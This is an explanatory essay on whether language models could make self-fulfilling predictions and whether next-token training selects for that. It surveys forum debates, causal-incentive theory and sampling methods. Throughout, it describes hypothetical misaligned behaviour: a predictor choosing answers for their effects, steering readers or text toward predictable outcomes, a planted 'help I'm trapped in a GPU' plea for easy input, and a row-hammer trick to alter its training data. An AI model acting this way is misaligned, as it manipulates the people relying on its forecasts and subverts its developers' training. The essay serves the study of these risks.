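# Self-fulfilling predictions in language models, and whether training selects for them

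## What it would mean for a language model to fulfil its own predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true at least partly because somebody made it. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of a text, and everything a model writes comes from those predictions. Since at least 2019, AI safety researchers have asked whether such a model might come to choose predictions because making them causes them, or the text after them, to come true, and whether training would push it to do so.

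Suppose several thousand depositors ask the same chatbot whether their bank will fail before the end of the month, and the chatbot puts the chance at 70 per cent. Some of them move their money, and others do the same when they hear about the transfers. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so this one closes, and the forecast looks accurate even though it helped cause the closure.

The case is hypothetical, but the sociologist Robert K. Merton described and named the mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), also using a bank as his example. His fictional Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought the pattern was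 peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also noted that the error is hard to detect, because the prophet can cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the start.

Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false at first, but a language model's prediction need not be false to fulfil itself. Suppose a model gives a bank a 70 per cent chance of failing. The bank may already have been shaky, or 70 per cent may be a fair estimate once thousands of depositors have read it, even if the chance was 2 per cent the evening before. Later writers loosened the definition. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*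 (King and Mertens, 2023) drops the requirement altogether. It requires only that someone finds a prediction credible, acts on it, and thereby brings about the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. In the same way, a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning was about to start one.

The wider definition suits language models better. Biggs also requires that somebody involved mistake the direction of causation, as the depositors do when they conclude that the bank was unsound all along. A model that chose a forecast for its effect would not be making this mistake, and this case worries safety researchers most.

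King and Mertens also point out that a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal, which matters for any system that learns from its results. One of their examples is police software that predicts where crime will occur. Commanders send extra patrols to the predicted place, and the patrols record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anyone who checks the forecast against the crime records will therefore count it as correct.

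### Training and use

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Next-token prediction means training the model to give high probability to the token that comes next. The usual measure of its accuracy is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

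Suppose the training data include a newspaper article with the words "the bank will fail". After "the bank will", the model gives "fail" a probability of 0.2, so its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it had given "fail" a probability of 0.8, the loss would have been about 0.22. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

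The log loss is a proper scoring rule, as *Simulators* (janus, 2022) points out, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. If "fail" follows in a fifth of such contexts, the best probability to give it is 0.2, and any higher or lower number increases the expected loss. This assumes that the proportion stays at a fifth whatever the model outputs, as it does when the text is a newspaper article written years ago.

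During this training, the model always reads the true preceding text, never its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing. Even if the model had given "survive" a probability of 0.7, the next step would present the original text, "the bank will fail", and score the model on its prediction of the word that followed.

When a language model generates text, it has no original to match. A program samples from the model by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, feeding the longer text back in, and repeating. In the bank example, the program draws "survive" seven times in ten, and when it does, the rest of the article is about a bank that survived because of the model's own prediction.

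When a language model is trained to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text, its predictions are scored but don't change the text on which it will later be scored. In the words of janus, the model "never generates text or otherwise influences its prompts during training". Once the model is in use, its predictions affect what follows, but they usually receive no score. A chatbot's earlier statements may lead it into a contradiction, for example, or its answer may move a market. People who confuse the two settings infer that training must have rewarded such effects. That inference requires a link from the effect back to the loss, which teacher forcing on existing text does not provide. Developers now usually follow this training with further training on text that the model itself has sampled, where the separation no longer holds.

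### Three phenomena under one name

People use "self-fulfilling" in at least three senses when discussing language models, and an argument about one sense often has little relevance to the others.

In the bank example, the forecast changes the event it is about because readers believe the forecast and act on it. Forecasts from a newspaper or a credit-rating agency can do the same, so the effect is not specific to language models.

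A model might also steer text towards what it finds easy to predict. This needs no reader, because the model's output can return to it as input. *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) imagines engineers asking a system to complete a sentence that names a promising material for solar cells. They then feed it journal articles on whatever material it names. Suppose that papers on pyrite are mostly confusing and papers on hematite are very clear. A system that compares whole continuations for coherence might answer "hematite" because of the papers to come, although it had better grounds for "pyrite". In another example, the system outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip, demanding a string of zeros as its next input. The plea is very unlikely text, but if it works, the zeros that follow are almost perfectly predictable.

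The name fits this behaviour only loosely, because answering "hematite" makes the system's expectation about the following text come true but does not make hematite a better material. After a commenter objected, Byrnes granted that the reasoning behind the hematite answer would be illogical. If a system is certain to receive pyrite papers after saying "pyrite", their strangeness should not count against that answer. He still thought that a system working by rules of thumb could make this mistake, as people do.

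The remaining use of the word concerns training text about AI that shapes how AI behaves. Novelists, journalists and safety researchers have written a great deal about machines that deceive their makers, and models learn from this writing. In this case, people make the predictions and the model fulfils them. Models can also contribute predictions once their output is published and developers collect it for the next round of training. When a reader raised this loop in the comments under *Simulators*, janus called it a legitimate problem that people might not take seriously enough "because it sounds absurd".

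The question of whether a model would choose predictions for their consequences applies both to forecasts that change events and to the steering of text. Writing about AI could lead a model to do this, because a model trained on many descriptions of a scheming predictor might learn to behave like one. Researchers have run experiments to test how much training text about AI affects models' behaviour.

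### Effect, selection and aim

Suppose the bank in the earlier example failed because depositors read the forecast. The forecast had that effect because of how depositors and banks behave, and a coin toss would have had the same effect if depositors had trusted it. We still wouldn't know whether training selected for such forecasts, or whether the model was aiming at anything.

Training selects for a behaviour when the behaviour lowers the loss or raises the reward, and the weight updates therefore make it more common. To find out whether this happened, one has to check what data the developers used to compute the loss and whether the model's outputs could have altered those data. The bank's collapse is no evidence either way if nobody fed the outcome back into training.

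A model that aims to fulfil its own predictions would represent, inside the network, what its answer will do and choose the answer for that reason. Researchers call this sort of aim a mesa-objective, meaning an aim that a trained model itself pursues and that may differs from what its developers trained it on. Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the idea, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta", because the optimisation happens one level below where one was looking for it. For example, a network trained to escape mazes in which the exit is always green may learn to pursue exits or to pursue green things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested on an exit of another colour. A language model trained for low loss on fixed text might likewise learn to pursue accuracy by any available means, including influencing the world to make its predictions come true.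 It could look exactly like an ordinary predictor during training, because its predictions cannot change the training text.

Each of these can occur without the others. A chatbot whose weights no longer change can cause a bank run by predicting one, without any selection having taken place. A model could acquire the aim of fulfilling its predictions through an accident of generalisation, though training never favoured that aim. Selection without aim is harder to picture, but the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described something close to it in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). In Demski's example, a person often does what a prediction machine predicts they will do, and keeps consulting it. The machine learns the person's habits, its predictions make those habits more regular, and it settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions. Together,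 the machine and the person arrive at some self-confirming predictions, although no part of the machine is looking for them.

In an earlier comment in the same discussion, Demski distinguished a mere tendency to make self-fulfilling predictions from making them strategically to lower the loss. He also distinguished lowering the loss on the current question from lowering it over a long run of questions. In this debate, a predictor that tries to lower the loss only on the current question is called myopic. It could still favour an answer that makes itself true, but it would not give a worse-scoring answer now to get easier questions later.

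Such a process settles on a fixed point, which is a prediction that still matches the true probabilities after it has been announced. John_Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realizes that it would make investors sell, after which the shares would no longer be overvalued. So the analyst drops the column and looks for another whose forecast will come true even after people have read it.

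Fixed points and self-fulfilling predictions are related but different. The forecast of the comet's return is trivially a fixed point, because announcing it changes nothing. If announcing a 70 per cent chance that the bank will fail raises the chance from 2 per cent to only 40, the forecast is not a fixed point, but it still contributed to the failure if the bank goes under. A single bank may have several fixed points, including a low number that leaves depositors calm and a high one that starts a bank run. A forecast may also defeat itself, if it alarms the central bank into a rescue.

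John_Maxwell argued that looking for a fixed point, as the analyst does, is an extra step that a plain predictor would not take by default. Demski replied that a learning system can reach a fixed point without looking for one.

### Where the question came from

Most of this vocabulary came together on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post work in progress. Byrnes described his 2019 post as brainstorming and left readers to work out whether the language models of the day behaved this way, under exactly what conditions, and whether anyone could prove the answer by experiment. Demski wrote a story the same year about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. In October 2019, John_Maxwell responded to the story with a post offering $100 for the first crisp account of how such a machine might go wrong if it had no special notion of itself.

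One commenter there, Lukas Finnveden, argued with John_Maxwell before they realised they were imagining different kinds of training. John_Maxwell meant offline training, on fixed data that the model's outputs cannot change. Finnveden meant online training, in which the machine makes a prediction, the world responds, and the loss depends on what happens next. He argued that online training selects for machines that find fixed points, because their predictions come true. He agreed that a machine trained only on data it could not influence, and then frozen, probably would not look for fixed points.

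The question came up again in September 2022 in the comments on *Simulators*, an essay about the nature of models trained on next-token prediction. Adam Jermyn told janus that, as he understood it, such a model might end up pursuing self-fulfilling predictions, but training does not specifically select for this because the model cannot affect which token comes next in the training text. "Yup exactly!" janus replied. Jermyn's summary combines two claims that need separate support, that training on text gives no incentive to pursue self-fulfilling predictions and that a model could pursue them anyway. Jermyn also assumes that the model cannot influence its training data, which Finnveden had stated as a condition.

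## The case that training on fixed text gives no such incentive

Jermyn's assumption that the model cannot influence its training data holds when developers collect all the text before training starts. The loss formula then shows whether a self-fulfilling prediction could lower a model's loss.

### The loss on a fixed document

Take a document of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, that somebody finished writing before training began. The model's loss on the document is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens:

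L = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines teacher-forced training by this sum, but reverses the sign and maximises it. The paper contrasts this with sampling, where the model's own earlier tokens replace the x's to the right of each bar.

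In the formula, only p depends on the model. Every x comes from the document, whether it is the token being predicted or part of the context before it.

The formula also shows why a model cannot lower its loss by steering towards easier text. Suppose that after a certain kind of context the next token is "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.204 nats. Of that, 0.693 is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have, and the other 0.511 comes from the model's own error. Better predictions remove the error. Steering towards easier text would require lowering the entropy, which no output can do because the text is already written.

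Steven Byrnes, whose 2019 post had raised the worry about manipulative predictions, distinguished prediction from "postdiction", or guessing something that has already happened, in his 2021 post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. A train passenger who expects to arrive early, and reviews that reasoning when the train doesn't, is learning from a prediction. During training, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, guessed words that somebody had probably written years before. Byrnes argued that training therefore gives no incentive to manipulate the world, because "the answer is already locked in when the system is guessing it".

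Byrnes had stated the conditions more fully in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). Developers must decide in advance which data the model will see, which parts it will have to predict, and in what order. The order matters because if developers choose the next batch of documents based on how well the model did on the last one, its outputs affect its data, and the argument no longer applies to that training run.

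### What lies upstream of the loss

Janus agreed with Jermyn's summary and added a general test. The test is to identify which variables causally affect the loss, and which of those training can adjust.

Most current language models are transformers. As a transformer reads each token, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, and a mechanism called attention makes these available at later positions. The activations at the tenth token can therefore affect the loss at the eleventh, the fiftieth and the five-hundredth. The output at the tenth token is a list of probabilities for the next token. Training uses it in only one term of the sum, so it affects the loss only through its own accuracy.

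Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal version of this test in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows stand for causal influence, with one node for the decision and others for the utility that the system maximises. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting more utility. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

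Their example is a recommender system that earns utility when users click on posts. The posts change users' opinions, which change what users click on, so the choice of posts affects the system's utility through those opinions. The recommender might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase the reward.

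For next-token prediction on fixed text, we can treat the choice of weights as the decision and minus the loss as the utility. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the weights to the activations, then to the outputs, then to the loss. Arrows also lead out of the text, because the model reads it and the loss depends on it, but no arrow leads into it. The theorem therefore implies that training can give an incentive to control the activations but not the text.

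Even when the theorem rules out an incentive to control something, a system can still affect it. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may change some variable as a side effect, even when that variable has no influence on the utility. For example, a chatbot trained only on old newspapers can start a bank run without any incentive to do so. They also warn that the causal relationships have to be known. If the diagram leaves out a real arrow, applying the theorem can wrongly rule out an incentive.

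Computer hardware could in principle let a network's computations alter the token about to be used for scoring. The training text sits in a machine's memory, and an attack called row-hammer changes bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing the cells next to them. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* answers this by looking at how developers compute the updates. They use backpropagation, which works out how each weight affects the loss by applying calculus to the network's intended operations. A memory fault is not one of those operations, so Byrnes concludes that if a network happened to develop a row-hammer trick, training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it. A method that altered the weights at random, ran the system again and kept whatever lowered the measured loss would preserve the trick and improve it. The case for safety here therefore depends on the learning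 method as well as the data.

### Computing ahead and steering ahead

In his first comment to janus, Jermyn suggested that a language model might well give up some accuracy on the current token to make the next one easier to predict. This could mean that the model spends part of its computation preparing for later tokens, or that it chooses its output so that easier tokens follow. Training on fixed text can reward the model for preparing, because activations at one token can affect the loss on later tokens, but it cannot reward the model for choosing its output this way.

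*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), an essay drafted mostly with GPT-4, gives two examples of models preparing for later text. In a chess game, working out how the opponent might reply helps a model predict even the next move. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely "is", which a model can predict without knowing any geography. Models still begin retrieving the tower's location as soon as they read the name, which helps them predict a later mention of Paris.

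The essay also describes an informal experiment in which its author and colleagues trained four ordinary transformers and four modified ones, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. In the modified models, training updates could not adjust earlier activations to improve later predictions. The smallest modified model did almost as well as its ordinary counterpart, but the gap grew with model size. The researchers had no figures to publish and asked readers not to treat the result as strong evidence. It does fit the theory, since it suggests that ordinary training rewards computation that helps predict later tokens.

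Whether a model gives up accuracy on the current token to gain accuracy on later ones depends on its capacity. One commenter doubted that this would happen in a network of unlimited size, and others agreed that it would not. A finite network has to divide its capacity, and when the current token is easy to predict, it can use more of that capacity for later ones.

Another commenter illustrated the difference with a small model. Each training example consists of an input x and two results, z₁ and z₂. One component, f, turns x into a summary. A second component, g₁, predicts z₁ from the summary, and a third, g₂, predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁. Suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in complicated ways when z₁ is 1. Training gives g₁ no incentive to steer toward the easier case by predicting 0 too often, because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicts.

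The shared component f, by contrast, serves both predictions. If f is small, training may make it compute ahead at the expense of the present, dropping some detail useful for z₁ to keep more that is useful for z₂. But training gives f no incentive to push g₁ towards 0 either. The commenter stressed that for f this conclusion depends on teacher forcing. If training fed g₁'s guess to g₂ and let the updates flow back through that guess, it would push f to shape the guess in ways that improve g₂'s prediction.

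The incentive to compute ahead can also be weak in practice. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe path-finding puzzles in which teacher forcing reveals so much of the answer that models fail to learn the planning needed for the first step.

Looping shows the same gap between training and use. Text sampled from a language model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, since each repetition makes another more likely. janus noted that training gives no direct incentive to fix this, because the model never has to continue from its own bad output during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss the related problem of accumulating errors. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 per cent. Teacher forcing can lower the error rate per token, but the loss includes no term for what the model writes after its own mistake.

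Loops are useful evidence for the argument because they are easy to predict. A training method would encourage them if it rewarded steering towards predictable text, and would discourage them if it scored the quality of whole generated texts. Training on fixed text does not directly encourage or discourage them.

### What the plea for zeros would earn

In Byrnes's example, a system is predicting the end of a sentence about a new European Union law. Instead of naming a law, it outputs "Help I'm trapped in a GPU" (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs such models) and a demand for an input of zeros. The figures below are invented to illustrate this example, and they treat the plea as a single token.

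Suppose the model starts with accurate probabilities for the next token, then moves a tenth of the probability of every ordinary token to the plea. If the token that actually follows had probability p, it now has 0.9p, so the loss on that token rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, whatever p was. The rest of the document is still the same text about European law, so the loss on each later token is unchanged and nothing offsets the increase.

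Now suppose a program does draw a token from the model's probabilities and add it to the stream, the operators type zeros whenever the plea appears, and training counts the losses on what they type. Let the loss be 3 nats per token on ordinary text and 0.1 on the zeros. Each plea then lowers the total loss over the next 100 tokens by 290 nats. The program draws the plea one time in ten, so the expected reduction is about 29 nats, while giving the plea that probability adds only 0.105 nats. The plea would still lower the expected loss if the operators typed zeros after only one in every 275 pleas.

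With fixed text, the plea doesn't reduce later loss at all, whatever numbers we choose, because the model's output never reaches the stream. Once outputs reach the stream, the reduction in later loss can easily be hundreds of times the loss the plea adds. A learning method would still have to credit the plea for that reduction before it could select for it.

### What an update responds to

In 2019, a commenter called interstice made two objections to Byrnes's examples. One was that gradient descent moves a model only towards what it observes. If the model predicts "The EU will pass potato laws" and the text reads "The EU will pass corn laws", the update makes "corn" more likely and "potato" less likely.

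The size of the update shows this. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token. If the model gave "potato" a probability of 0.6 and "corn" 0.1, and the next token in the document is "corn", the gradient pushes the score for "corn" up with a strength of 0.9, the distance from 0.1 to 1, and the score for "potato" down with a strength of 0.6. The update would be the same even if articles about potato laws were so repetitive that the next hundred tokens would have been very easy to predict, because the document contains no such article.

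Byrnes had recently made much the same argument in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He wrote that each gradient descent update changes the model so that it would have been more likely to correctly predict the piece of data it had just seen. He thought that if a system happened to develop a strategy of seeking easier data, later updates would be just as likely to discard the strategy as to keep it.

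Byrnes's even odds understate the case for behaviour that shows up during training. The plea for zeros adds 0.105 nats to the loss every time the model gives it a tenth of the probability, so gradient descent would remove it. Even odds apply better to a disposition that leaves the training outputs unchanged, such as a habit that would appear only in contexts the documents never contain. Training neither encourages nor discourages such a habit.

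Byrnes later added a note to that post saying he had become less confident in the argument. He replied to interstice that steering might arise as a by-product of other useful reasoning, even if gradient descent never rewarded it. By 2021 he saw this as one more entry in a "long boring list of possible reasoning errors", though by then he was thinking of prediction as one component of a larger system.

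### Why an easy sequel does not favour an opening

interstice's other objection concerned the solar-cell example, in which the system prefers "hematite" to "pyrite" because papers on hematite are easier to read. If a model has a consistent probability distribution over whole texts, the difficulty of what follows a word does not count against the word.

Suppose the model gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4. After "pyrite", it assigns equal probability to 1,000 different papers, and after "hematite", to just two. Each text that begins with "pyrite" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.0006, and each text that begins with "hematite" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Each pyrite text is far less probable than either hematite text, but the 1,000 pyrite texts together have a probability of 0.6, so a program that samples from the model will write "pyrite" six times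 in ten.

A next-token model has this consistency automatically. It has no separate estimate for whole texts, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible continuations of "pyrite" must add up to 1, so they cannot change the probability of "pyrite" itself.

interstice added that training respects the same separation. When the model does badly on a confusing paper about pyrite, the update improves its predictions of that paper. If "pyrite" was easy to predict where it appeared, the update leaves alone the weights that produced it. In a large network the same weights serve many purposes, so an update for one token may disturb another, but such a disturbance has no systematic tendency to favour words with easy sequels.

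### Decoding by search

The pyrite argument assumes that the program samples from the model's probabilities. interstice stated this condition and accepted that a program that outputs the single most likely text would behave as Byrnes feared. With the numbers above, the most likely whole text begins with "hematite" and has probability 0.2, against 0.0006 for the most likely text that begins with "pyrite", even though the model gives "pyrite" a higher probability as the answer.

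Some decoding methods, which turn a model's probabilities into text, search among possible texts. Beam search, for example, keeps a few of the most likely partial texts at each step, extends all of them, and drops the less likely results. A text with a less likely opening can therefore end up more likely overall if its continuation is more predictable.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) studied a method between ordinary sampling and searching for the single most likely text. The method raises the probability of every whole text to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones. Karan and Du proved that the method differs from low-temperature sampling, which people often confuse it with. Low-temperature sampling is a common setting that applies the power to each next-token choice separately. For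 the solar-cell example with α = 2, the chances of each answer are as follows.

| Decoding method | "pyrite" | "hematite" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69% | 31% |
| Sampling whole texts raised to the power 2 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Taking the single likeliest whole text | 0% | 100% |

Low-temperature sampling only strengthens the model's existing preference for "pyrite". Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power, such as squaring them, reverses that preference, because squaring reduces a total probability more when it is spread over many continuations.

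Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, separate the effect of the text that follows a token from the token's own probability. A token's weight is its own probability raised to the power α, multiplied by a lookahead factor. The factor is the sum, over all possible completions, of each completion's probability raised to the power α. With α = 2, the factor for "pyrite" is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001, and the factor for "hematite" is 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. In ordinary sampling α is 1, so the factor is the sum of the probabilities of all completions, which is 1 for every token. The text that follows a token therefore has no effect on its weight, which is interstice's argument in algebraic form.

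Karan and Du used existing models with up to about 7 billion weights, without training them further. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrites part of a text and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns higher probability. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, the results came close to those of the same models after reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them. Karan and Du credit the method with an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens".

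Talwar and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. They found that such algorithms do not reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A simpler procedure, which occasionally keeps and copies the most likely partial texts, recovered most of the gains of one of the newer algorithms. They conclude that these algorithms work as searches guided by likelihood. The disagreement matters little for steering, because an algorithm that searches for likely text will favour openings with predictable continuations whether or not it reaches the intended distribution.

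In all these cases, the weights are unchanged from next-token training. The same model that answers "pyrite" six times in ten under ordinary sampling answers "hematite" almost every time under the search. Anyone who saw only the answers might conclude that training had taught the model to steer. To tell whether training or the search is responsible, an experimenter has to know how the program chose the text, and preferably repeat the test with ordinary sampling.

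Training can also move the search into the weights. Talwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on text the models had sampled themselves, with a reward based on the probability the original model assigned to the whole text. An early output then affects the reward through its influence on everything that follows, so the fixed-data argument no longer applies.

### What the argument leaves open

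A network that learned exactly what training on fixed text rewards would estimate what comes next as though its estimate had no effect. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness and observes that it reduces accuracy. A consequence-blind forecaster in the position of John_Maxwell's stock analyst would publish the column on overvalued shares, investors would sell, and the forecast would turn out wrong. The essay accepts this loss because a model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no reason to seek power or influence as a means to better predictions. Such a model could still write text in which a character seeks power, if that is the text it expects.

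A network is not guaranteed to learn exactly this. janus told Jermyn that training incentives are not strict constraints on what a model computes, and that nobody yet understands these networks well enough to rule out that they care about the effects of their predictions. He also said he knew of no convincing argument that a model would develop this aim rather than any other.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes went further than janus. He saw nothing in gradient descent that would push a model trained by postdiction to form any concept that its computations affect the outside world. That seems too strong for a language model, because newspapers report on forecasts that move markets and chatbots that mislead their users, and a model has to represent such effects to predict the articles well. But training on fixed text does not reward a model for choosing an output for its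 effects.

Two networks that give the same probabilities on every training document have the same loss. The loss therefore cannot favour either one, even if one would behave differently if it detected that its output could change what came next.

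## The case that the aim could arise without being selected for

When two networks have the same loss, other factors determine which one training produces. These might include habits of reasoning that usually help with prediction, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple networks, and the stories about AI in the training text. Researchers have argued that each of these could lead a model to choose predictions for their effects, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Most of the arguments appeared in forum posts, and other people answered them in the comments.

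### An update in the wrong direction

Byrnes noted that training a system to predict the next word also rewards it for recognising the wider context. A television viewer who notices that a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame much better, and has also implicitly predicted something about the next few minutes. Byrnes expected a capable system to look everywhere for such contexts and for the causes of the data it was about to receive. Those causes might include its own outputs. Training would not reward the system for discovering this, but it does reward a general search for patterns, which could lead to the discovery.

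Now suppose the system considers X likely and Y unlikely, and then learns that X reliably causes Y. In the bank example, let X be the answer "the bank will probably fail", with probability 0.7, and Y a bank run, with probability 0.02. If the answer always starts a run, a run must be at least as probable as the answer. The system can resolve the conflict by raising the probability of a run to at least 0.7 or cutting the probability of the answer to 0.02 or less.

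Only the first repair is correct, because the answer affects whether a bank run happens, not the other way around. A system that makes the second repair reasons that bank runs are rare, so it will probably not say anything that starts one, and it therefore tells the depositors that their bank is sound. It has then chosen its answer partly for the effects the answer would have. Byrnes did not think all such answers would be dangerous, but he suspected that some could be catastrophic.

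interstice's point about consistency, made against the "pyrite" example, applies to the second repair as well. Byrnes conceded the logic but expected advanced AI systems to rely on shortcuts, as people do when they commit the conjunction fallacy and judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts. He did not know how to build a practical reasoner that could be trusted never to make this mistake. A system may also consider something improbable without any record of why, and in that case he thought the question of which belief to revise might have no solution.

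Another commenter partly agreed with Byrnes, arguing that it is not enough to say the error is illogical, because a system that works out its expectations step by step will keep finding conflicts among its beliefs without knowing how to settle them. The commenter also pointed out that a system learning only next-token probabilities gains no information by looking ahead. A system that learns to fill blanks anywhere in a text might gain some, because it could check a guess against its own predictions in the other direction. The commenter still doubted that training would reward strategic behaviour in either case.

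interstice's guarantee covers the probabilities that a network outputs. It does not cover the content of what the network writes, and current models often write out pages of reasoning before they answer. A chatbot could put the bad inference about the bank run into plain words while drawing every token from a perfectly consistent distribution. Byrnes's error is therefore possible in today's systems, whatever the status of the "pyrite" example.

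But an error of this kind is not yet an aim, because it pushes the output towards whatever consequences the system already treated as normal, and those differ from one question to the next. When a commenter asked what goal such a system would be manipulating people towards, Byrnes wrote that he was not sure and kept changing his mind.

### Whether a predictor would single itself out

Byrnes's argument holds only if the system recognises its own outputs as causes of later data. Evan Hubinger and John_Maxwell disagreed in the thread about the $100 prize over whether a predictor would recognise this by default.

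Maxwell called current learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists". An algorithm trained on data about itself looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. A prediction machine's model of the world might therefore include the machine itself and the fact that it makes accurate forecasts, but represent the machine in the same way as everything else. Maxwell thought the machine would need extra code to give itself special treatment, which he called having an ego.

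Hubinger replied that training is biased towards simple functions. If the data contain so much information about the predictor that it has to model itself, the network holds the same information twice, once in the mechanism that makes its predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler network would use one mechanism for both, and Hubinger said that this sharing is exactly what Maxwell had called an ego.

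Maxwell objected that the data are usually not about the model. He said the zip program does not compress its own source code to almost nothing just because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that the relevant simplicity is that of the network, not the data. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, training produces all the machinery that makes predictions, so a second copy would make the network more complex.

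Maxwell then proposed a test in which some of a model's weights are hidden and the model is asked to work them out from the rest, and predicted that it would do terribly. Hubinger thought this was the wrong task, because a model can reuse its way of predicting without understanding its weights.

By the end of the exchange, Maxwell granted that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but he still denied that it would recognise itself. A person who sees staplers around an office can assume that they all work alike without concluding that they are all the same stapler. The exchange ended with Hubinger saying that he and Maxwell disagreed.

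The stapler example shows a gap in Hubinger's argument. A network can be simpler if it reuses its own machinery to predict the transcripts of other chatbots, and it can do this without representing that a person is about to read its next token. Cohen and Hutter give Maxwell some support in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an agent has to know the consequences of its possible actions but need not identify itself with any object in the world. Current planning algorithms don't identify themselves this way, and Cohen and Hutter know of no theoretical limit that this places on their performance.

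Hubinger's condition, that the data contain enough about the predictor, is easier to meet now than it was in 2019. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a broad blocklist for web text about AI and about menacing non-human characters, which flagged 9.3 per cent of their main training data. But that text was written before their models existed, so it describes other systems. A model would still have to infer that it is the kind of machine the text describes, and researchers have since tested models for this self-knowledge.

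Resolving the dispute would not show whether the predictor is dangerous. Maxwell compared his machine to an aspiring neuroscientist, who learns about the brain as an object like any other. Hubinger replied that neuroscientists pursue goals very effectively. Equally, a predictor that recognised itself would still need a reason to use that knowledge.

### Fixed points without self-awareness

In November 2019, a month after he offered the prize, Maxwell published a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. It describes ways a predictor could arrive at self-fulfilling answers without any notion of itself.

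One of them requires only a belief in some very reliable predictor. A system might forecast by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is consistent. The system's only information about a certain forecasting machine, which may or may not be the system itself, is that the machine's forecasts always come true. In the first draft, the machine gives a bank a 70 per cent chance of failing.

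Suppose the bank's true chance of failure is 2 per cent plus half of the figure the machine announces. Announcing 70 per cent makes the true chance 37 per cent, which contradicts the machine's perfect record. The system changes the announcement to 37 per cent, but that makes the true chance 20.5 per cent, so it revises again. The figures approach 4 per cent, which is a fixed point because 2 plus half of 4 is 4, even though the system is only removing contradictions.

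Asked to explain this more slowly, Maxwell described a person who consults one prediction machine while a second machine tries to forecast what that person will do. As he wrote it out, he realised that the result was not certain. If the announcement is changed to match the events, the events may no longer follow from it, so a single revision may not make the story more plausible. He still thought that stories containing a fixed point would be among the most plausible, and that a good search would tend to end at one. Beam search could do so by starting many stories with different announcements and dropping those in which the reliable machine turned out to be wrong.

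The follow-up also considers a predictor that simulates itself making the prediction, which involves simulating that simulation, and so on. If each level underestimates its computing power, the innermost simulation may crash first. The level above it predicts what the world does after a crash, the next level predicts what the world does after hearing that prediction, and each further level adds another step like those in the bank example.

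Ordinary repeated use could have the same effect. Operators who distrust an answer may ask the question again, and each time the system has new data on how people reacted to its last answer. Eventually the answer stops changing. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could drift to a fixed point in the same way, even if neither has any information about itself.

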